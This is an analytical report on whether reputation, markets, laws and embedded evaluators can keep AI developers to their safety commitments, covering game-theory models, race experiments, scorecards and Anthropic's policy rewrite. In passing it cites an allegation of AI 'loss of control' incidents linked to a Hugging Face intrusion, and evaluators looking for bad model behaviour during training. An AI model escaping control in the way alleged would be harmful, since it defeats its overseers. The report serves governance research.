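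Customers often cannot tell whether a developer has been careful. Askell and colleagues note that consumers cannot judge the safety of aviation software, and expect them to have similar trouble with complex AI models. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor plan if a failure could be catastrophic. The person harmed may also not be the customer. When a court buys a biased tool for assessing defendants, the defendants suffer and the court may have little reason to complain.

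Press coverage can make up for some of the public's ignorance. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, give two examples. In 2024, Google adjusted its AI search answers after one went viral for suggesting glue in pizza sauce. After The Guardian reported that contractors were listening to confidential Siri recordings, Apple apologised and began asking users for permission. In both cases the public could easily understand the fault, and the company could fix it without giving up much. It is less clear that customers would punish a developer for skipping a test they had never heard of.

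Investors have a strong interest in avoiding ordinary scandals but a weaker one in avoiding disasters. Askell and colleagues point out that a company cannot lose more than it is able to pay, so it may give too little weight to the very worst outcomes. The same is true of its shareholders. Share prices do respond to safety failures in other industries, as the drug and car recalls showed, but those failures were faults in products already on sale. Investors have no comparable event to react to when a developer quietly weakens an internal safeguard.

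Governments can impose the largest penalties but are probably the slowest to act. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who cannot measure a system's risks may be too strict or too lenient, and that AI companies can often move to another country. A government's response also depends only partly on reputation. Canceling a contract because it no longer trusts a developer is a reputational penalty, but a fine for breaking a law would deter even a company that nobody trusted in the first place.

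Staff know the most about a developer's conduct and can act the soonest. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 employees, shows that many are willing to criticise the race in public, though signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. A company can also protect its reputation by making it harder for staff to speak. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues describe how OpenAI's contracts barred departing employees from disparaging the company, until Vox revealed the clauses and OpenAI removed them.

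### The "race to the top"

Recruits may influence the companies they turn down. Dario Amodei argues this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay that the blog thezvi quotes at length. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom chose it because it was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

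In what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", the company shows by example that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for talent then pushes rivals to copy it. Rivals do not need to meet or sign anything, and they can hear all year from candidates who turned them down. But the evidence is the recollection of a chief executive who has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, likes the effect but doubts that the messages are always sincere. Candidates know that Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, so some may praise its safety practices to get the job. Suppose 30% of recruits chose Anthropic because of a certain practice, and half of the rest falsely claim that they did too. Rivals then hear this reason from 65% of recruits and overestimate how much the practice matters to them. The mistake may do some good by encouraging rivals to adopt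 the practice, but the benefit could fade as they learn more about why people accept jobs.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic builds ever more powerful AI so that others will take its example seriously, which encourages them to build more powerful AI as well as to copy its safeguards. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safeguards badly inadequate. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

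The argument also explains why practices spread better than it explains why companies keep to them. Recruits choose an employer based on what it has announced, before they see how it behaves. A rival could therefore win recruits back by announcing the same practice and following it loosely. The risk of losing them later may deter it, because people who joined because of a promise are likely to notice when the company breaks it, and to be angry enough to leave.

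Amodei does not think such pressures are enough. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, and says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. Mowshowitz supports these laws but worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the rules but reveals little.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues offer a way to work out which responses would help most. In their model, two companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly, and five factors make a company more willing to cooperate. One is high trust, meaning confidence that the other company will cooperate. The other four concern the payoffs. For the payoffs of 150, 60, 10 and −100, the table shows how far each would have to change, on its own, before A would keep its promise, assuming A is 90% sure that B will keep its promise.

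| Factor | Payoff to A that it concerns | Payoff now | Payoff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both keep the promise | 60 | 162 or more |
| Low advantage | Only A breaks it | 150 | 48 or less |
| Low exposure | Only A keeps it | −100 | 820 or more |
| Shared downside | Both break it | 10 | −910 or less |

When A already trusts B, compensating A for being cheated hardly helps, because A does not expect to be cheated. Rewarding mutual restraint or making cheating less profitable is far more effective. Customers can reward mutual restraint by paying more for safe products, and staff can make cheating less profitable by leaving a company that cheats. An audience that punished A for a breach regardless of what B did would need to impose a loss of 92 to deter A, or 110 if A did not trust B at all.

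This model covers a single encounter, but real companies deal with each other repeatedly. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their analysis too pessimistic. In a repeated game, the prospect of future cooperation raises the value of keeping a promise today, and the threat of retaliation lowers the value of breaking it. With grim trigger and a discount factor of 0.8, for example, A should keep its promise if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to keep its own, whereas in a single encounter A should break its promise however likely B is to keep its own.

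The reply is right about the direction of the error, but its argument depends on the companies meeting often enough. The five factors show what helps cooperation, but not how long a gap between encounters it can survive. They also don't separate reputation from other incentives. In the table, a fine of 110 has the same effect as losing 110 in sales, although a developer might avoid the lost sales by hiding what it did.

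### Users who read the news

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ask whether reputation can get developers to make safe products without fines. In their model, users and developers meet at random. A developer earns 0.4 whenever a user adopts its product. In one version of the model, making the product safe costs the developer an extra 0.2. The user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Some users adopt every product and some adopt none. Others follow a careless news outlet that is right half the time, or pay 0.05 to follow a careful one that is right 90% of the time. Over time, users and developers copy whichever strategies are doing well.

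The payoffs imply three thresholds:

- A safe product is 80 percentage points more likely than an unsafe one to win over a user who follows the careful outlet, which is worth 0.32 to the developer. No other users tell the two apart. Since safety costs 0.2 whoever the user is, it pays only if more than about 63% of users follow the careful outlet.
- Once more than about 88% of developers are safe, users do better to adopt everything and save the cost of the news.
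- When fewer than about 30% of developers are safe, even users of the careful outlet lose on average, so users do better to adopt nothing.

The first two thresholds produce a cycle. Users who pay for careful news make safety profitable, so most developers become safe. Users then stop paying for that news, and unsafe developers move in to exploit them. Careful news becomes valuable again, and the cycle repeats.

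The third threshold can end the cycle. In one run that began with 50% of developers safe, the population cycled indefinitely. In another that began with 45% safe, users stopped using AI and every developer became unsafe. With somewhat different costs, 38.6% of more than a million starting mixes ended in this collapse. Small simulated populations, in which players sometimes tried a new strategy at random, could recover from it.

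This result depends on reputation alone, but the model makes it much easier for reputation to work by letting users learn about a developer's conduct before they decide whether to rely on that developer. News about real AI companies tends to come after the harm. The model also leaves out harm to anyone other than the user, so it applies better to a chatbot that leaks conversations than to a system that endangers the public.

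### Users who check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* models repeated interactions between the same user and developer, and defines trust as checking less often. Developers are either always safe or always unsafe, and an institution penalises the unsafe ones. Some users adopt a product without ever checking, while others check every time and stop using an unsafe product after the first bad experience.

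Users who check can make safety more profitable for a developer, even without a penalty. If a user who always checks would stay with a safe developer for ten rounds, an unsafe developer gets only one round of revenue from that user instead of ten. Safety is then more profitable as long as it costs less than 90% of the developer's revenue. But if all users adopt without checking, an unsafe developer loses no business, and safety is more profitable only if the penalty is larger than the cost of being safe.

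Users are likely to drift towards the second situation, because checking a safe developer costs money and finds nothing. The study found three long-run outcomes: users may adopt nothing while developers are unsafe, adopt unsafe products widely, or adopt safe products widely. The last outcome requires both a binding penalty that exceeds the cost of safety and users who can still afford to check occasionally.

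A user can check less often by trusting gradually. One who checked the first three of 20 encounters and then one in ten of the rest would make about 24% as many checks as one who checked every time. However, a company could build a reputation in order to exploit it, by behaving well until the user checks less often and then cheating. The model doesn't allow for this, so it may make gradual trust look safer than it is.

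### Business customers who pay for safety

Many of a developer's customers are companies that build its model into their own products, and they may be the first to suffer when it misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might offer customers bad legal advice. In the paper's economic model, one AI developer supplies several competing firms. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, through lost reputation or official penalties, but cost the developer nothing directly.

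The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model. Each firm has a target level of safety and adds whatever the developer does not provide. The firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others.

The developer may spend too little on safety data, even by the industry's own standard, because it shares the benefits with its customers. Suppose it charges a subscription and captures half of what its model is worth to each firm, and that its training data is moderately useful for the firms' work (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). If the firms also invest, the developer collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but they don't arrange this when they bargain separately.

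Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in this model, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Larger fines for accidents also raise investment. Because the model treats a fine and a damaged reputation as the same kind of loss, it cannot show that reputation alone would be enough. Tsoy also deliberately excludes catastrophic risks, for which the firms' own losses would least reflect the harm done.

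### Promises backed by sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies promises between rivals. In its model, two developers race for a prize worth far more than anything they earn on the way. A careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, but may suffer a disaster that destroys its winnings.

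Two equally matched developers split the prize whether both are careful or both are careless, but the careless pair reach it 1.5 times as fast. Carelessness is therefore better for both unless the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. A careless developer also beats a careful one outright. If a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be either, carelessness remains its better choice until the risk reaches 1 − 1/4.5, or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, both would gain from mutual safety, but competition pushes them away from it. (This counts only the developers' own winnings, so the public might want them to be careful well below 33%.)

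Punishing all carelessness would help in the middle range of danger, but it would also stop risks that are worth taking when the danger is low. A regulator that could not measure the danger would not know when to punish. Han and colleagues instead let the two developers promise each other before the race that they will be careful. A developer that promises and then cheats faces a sanction from its rival or an outside institution, while one that refuses to promise can be careless without penalty. They found that this led to socially beneficial outcomes at every level of risk in a short race.

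Even without the sanction, the promise helps a careful developer see which rivals are unwilling to commit. That developer can then be careful with rivals that commit and protect itself by racing against those that refuse. But a developer in the model can also promise and then cheat, and only the sanction makes that unprofitable. The result is therefore evidence for voluntary promises with binding penalties, not for promises that depend on a company's reputation.

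The sanction is also unusually powerful because it slows the cheat down. In one example, the honest developer gives up 0.3 of its own speed to reduce the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so the cheat falls behind. A real developer has no obvious way to do this to a rival, but a government or a company that supplies both developers with chips might be able to.

### People in an AI race

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han shows how people respond when only a rival observes them. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company. In each round, a safe choice earned 1 if the rival was also safe and 0.6 if it was not, while an unsafe choice earned 2.4 and 2 respectively. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and a tied pair shared it. But a player who won or tied could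 lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe multiplied by a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

Races lasted nine rounds on average. In a nine-round race, two players who were always safe would earn 59 each. Two who were always unsafe would earn about 61 each on average if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Yet players had a strong incentive to make a single unsafe choice. Even at the highest maximum risk, a player who made just one unsafe choice against a rival who was always safe would take the whole prize unless a 10% risk of losing it came true, and so would earn about 99 on average.

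The researchers expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. When the two were level and a player had been safe in the previous round, an unsafe choice by the rival raised the player's odds of being unsafe next by about 83%. If both had been safe, being a step ahead reduced those odds by about a quarter, though this second effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

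If developers respond to a breach by committing their own, one company's breach would make the next more likely, and a developer that is falling behind may need little excuse. Customers who leave a careless developer do not encourage further breaches in this way.

The experiment provides much less evidence about reputation. Participants had made no promises they could break and had no staff, customers or investors to lose. Unlike real developers, they saw exactly what their rival had done in each round. An unsafe choice also risked only the player's own earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han list reputational concerns among the features of real races that their design leaves out.

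### Language models in the same race

Language models cannot stand in for companies to fill this gap. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human participants in the same game. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

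GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but it chose its moves differently. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but one of the weakest predictors of what GPT-5.4-nano did. People also varied more. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the humans, but only two among Claude Opus 5's races.

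The models also made unsafe choices much more often when the researchers described their simulated company's executive as very fond of risk rather than very cautious. The increase ranged from 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Simulated developers' choices may therefore reflect the model and the prompt more than the incentives in the game.

A model may not even understand the game it is playing. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. A model that cannot work out what it would gain or lose from a breach is a poor test of whether the fear of losing a reputation would prevent one.

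## What AI developers have promised, and how a breach becomes visible

Staff, customers and governments can hold a developer to its word only if they know what it promised and can find out what it did. Since 2023, AI companies have made four main sets of shared promises. Some are so vague that it is hard to say what would break them, and others concern work that few outsiders see.

### Four sets of promises

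The White House obtained the first set of promises in 2023. Seven companies signed in July (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). They made eight commitments, which included attacking their own models to look for dangers (red-teaming), sharing information about risks with governments and each other, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, from theft. The companies set no deadline but intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, and nobody had the job of checking that they did.

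The promises were also unclear about which models they covered. The July version applied to models more powerful than any on the market at the time, so a company that lagged behind the leaders could argue that its next model was exempt. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the leading American developers, along with Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. One promise was easy to check. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) notes that signatories were to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

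Some signatories missed the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least four of the sixteen signatories still had none. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) listed Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, as having no published framework. Anyone could have noticed this breach by checking online.

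The frameworks are the third set of promises, and each company writes its own. The company typically tests each new model for dangerous capabilities and promises not to release a dangerous one without adequate safeguards. But the company usually runs the tests, interprets the results and decides which safeguards are adequate, so it may be the only one able to tell whether it has broken its promise.

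The fourth set is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its four main clauses. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the controls work, to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and to appoint an independent board committee to oversee all this.

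None of these clauses has a date. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single way of testing. A company could hire a friendly auditor for a narrow review and claim to have kept its word.

The table sorts some of the clauses by whether an outsider could check them without the company's help.

| Promise | An outsider can check | An outsider cannot check |
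|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Whether the company reports its models' abilities and limits, or pays people who find flaws | How well it protects its model weights, what it tells governments in private |
| Seoul, 2024 | Whether it published a framework on time | Whether it follows the framework |
| Safety frameworks | Whether the text has changed | Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold |
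| White House, 2026 | Whether it has named an auditor and a board committee | Whether its controls work and it fixes what they find |

The promises that outsiders can check are mostly easy to keep, so keeping them does little to show that a company would keep a harder one. Reputation would have to deter companies from breaking the promises in the right-hand column, but outsiders have the least information about whether those are kept.

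### Attempts to keep score

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen White House signatories on their conduct up to the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The average was 53%.

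A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, which the paper gives as 17% in one place and 23% in another because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies had no models that produce either, so they met most of this commitment automatically.

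The vague wording also made scoring difficult. The two researchers agreed on 76% of their initial scores, but they would have agreed on half if they had awarded points at random, at about the final rate. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. If two researchers with the same documents often disagree about whether a company kept a promise, the company can probably dispute any accusation that it broke one.

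Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise, not what they do. They compared the twelve frameworks with 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54%. The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices there would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Companies could close much of this gap by copying each other, without waiting for new research.

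Many of the frameworks would be hard to violate because they are loosely worded. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall everywhere without any company breaking its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores are based on written commitments, which may not reflect what a company does, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company could therefore raise its score just by writing a better document.

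The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, looks at conduct as well as documents. In its Summer 2026 index, it graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public material up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

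| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The letter grades make some small differences look larger. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C in this one, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D− by 0.05. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. The five companies that answered the survey also took the first five places. Answering gave them an extra chance to show how careful they are, and it also counted as one of the indicators, though they may well be more careful than the others.

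The three scorers broadly agree about who is ahead. The index and Wang and colleagues' study have four companies in common. Of these, both rank Anthropic and OpenAI first and second (in opposite orders), then Google, then Meta. Stelling and colleagues also put Anthropic first. The scorers agree less about how good the leaders are. Anthropic's framework got 34% from Stelling and colleagues and a B− in the index half a year later, though Anthropic had revised it in between. The agreement about who is ahead is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three scorers rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, and the index divides frameworks into the same four parts that Stelling and colleagues use.

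An overall safety grade is a poor guide to whether a company keeps its promises. Z.ai ranks above xAI, although both signed the Seoul commitments and only xAI published a framework. The institute attributes Z.ai's grade largely to Chinese regulation.

It is hard to tell whether the grades have had consequences. Meta rose from a D to a D+ after publishing a more detailed framework, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were also approaching. xAI got its F in July 2026 but was still able to sign the White House accord in September, alongside the companies with the best grades. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A good test would be whether candidates turn down a company's job offers more often after its grade falls.

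### Laws, tests and leaks

A law can make a company's own promise enforceable. Stelling and colleagues describe California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

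Laws such as SB 53 give a company a reason to promise less. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, and concludes that a company will file one document for the law and keep another "for real" if it has to. The legal document may be safe to enforce because it contains so little, while the more ambitious one still depends on reputation. Independent audits of companies' risk reports could help, but Mowshowitz asks who would choose the auditors and decide what the reports must contain.

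Lawsuits can also reveal information, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records, which customers and rivals cannot do. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who called the Hugging Face intrusion just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's allegation in a court case.

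Governments can test the models themselves. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. The American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. It thought at first that attackers could not exploit them, but then found a method that worked about half the time. Such tests find faults in a product but do not show whether a company followed its own policy, and in this case the public account came from OpenAI.

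In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on government review of powerful models before their release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), a draft allowed 90 days for the review, but the final version, which followed objections from the industry, allows 30. A review before release also comes too late to reveal what a company has already done with the model internally.

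Journalists sometimes find a breach by reading old documents. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the 2023 policy, and that its current policy defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. The main list of changes on its website did not mention dropping the original promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. A reader could have discovered the change at any time in those seven months, but only by comparing the two versions closely.

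Investigations after an incident can go deeper, but they start late and depend on the company's cooperation. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI admitted two staff members from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

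Employees who dare to speak can reveal what none of these methods would find. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Mowshowitz does not say whether the firings were justified, but he thinks they could discourage others from speaking to evaluators. They might do so even if OpenAI was right to fire the researchers, because other employees cannot easily tell what they are allowed to share.

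### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same. Such evaluators could see internal models, past decisions and unreported incidents, so a breach would be more likely to be discovered. This makes a developer more willing to keep its promise, even when it rarely deals with other developers.

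Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, named in early October, was the consulting firm Accenture, which did not look very independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

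Anthropic came closer to its promise on 15 October, when it gave six METR researchers employee-level access to its models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the researchers have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without Anthropic's approval, while those in the bottom tier carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

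OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's agreement is one of the most detailed, and the table compares it with METR's agreement with Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools much like those of the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
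| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and Apollo must involve it before any substantive talk with others |
| Publishing | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reporting what staff say | As for other findings | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

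The other three have narrower assignments. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's tests of its models' behaviour, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

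Outside researchers told NPR that this was far from what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read Slack, where employees message each other. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programmes, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

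Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and the evaluators are good. But he notes that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The accord requires only an outside evaluator, so OpenAI may have kept to it while falling short of Altman's more demanding pledge.

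Control over publication can matter as much as access. Suppose a customer thinks a developer is equally likely to have kept or broken a promise, and expects an evaluator to discover 80% of breaches. If the evaluator can publish whatever it finds, a clean report raises the chance that the developer kept its promise to 83%, well above the 69% needed to rely on the developer in the original trust game. If the developer can secretly suppress half the bad findings, a clean report raises the chance to about 63%, which is still too low. If the evaluator can say when a company has removed something important, readers at least won't mistake a censored report for a clean one. METR has this right at Anthropic, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions about OpenAI.

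METR soon used it, publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The assessment came from a separate project that began before the embedding programme. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, and that METR also interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the increase.

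METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but because of the redactions, outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it needs companies to give it access and free use of their models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses.

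The access still produced a finding that outsiders could hardly have reached without it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in what she described as her own reading, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood against that policy.

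## What AI developers did when their promises became costly

When a model approaches a danger threshold, its developer can accept the burden of keeping its promise, break the promise or rewrite it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause, the best-known promise in the industry. In November, it delayed a training run even though the pledge was gone. Reputation may have influenced both decisions, but so may several other motives.

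### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made its pledge to pause training in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. But Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge always had an exception, which Anthropic broadened in 2024.

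| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could do less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause unless it had adequate safeguards before the next danger level | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | The same | If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
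| 3.0 (February 2026) | To keep its existing safeguards, and to delay for stronger ones if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals have them | Whenever neither condition holds |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

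Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger a pause. The honest mechanic faces the same problem, since even an honest player is tempted to suppress a signal that would damage its reputation.

Anthropic's old policy required it to publish a case that it had certain risks under control once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and the duty attached to it, and kept only a higher threshold. A company trying to escape a promise just before having to keep it would have done the same. But Anthropic had published a report on the model's sabotage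 risks on 10 February, as it had promised to do while it was uncertain whether a model had reached the threshold.

Critics worried most about the loss of the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund argue that the pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger. A report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is too high but justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. They add that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let the pledge appear more binding than it was.

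Even so, they came to see the update more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to keep a promise it would not follow. They also valued the regular risk reports it introduced at the same time. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this is a permission, so nobody can accuse the company of breaking it.

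### Why a rewrite is harder to punish than a breach

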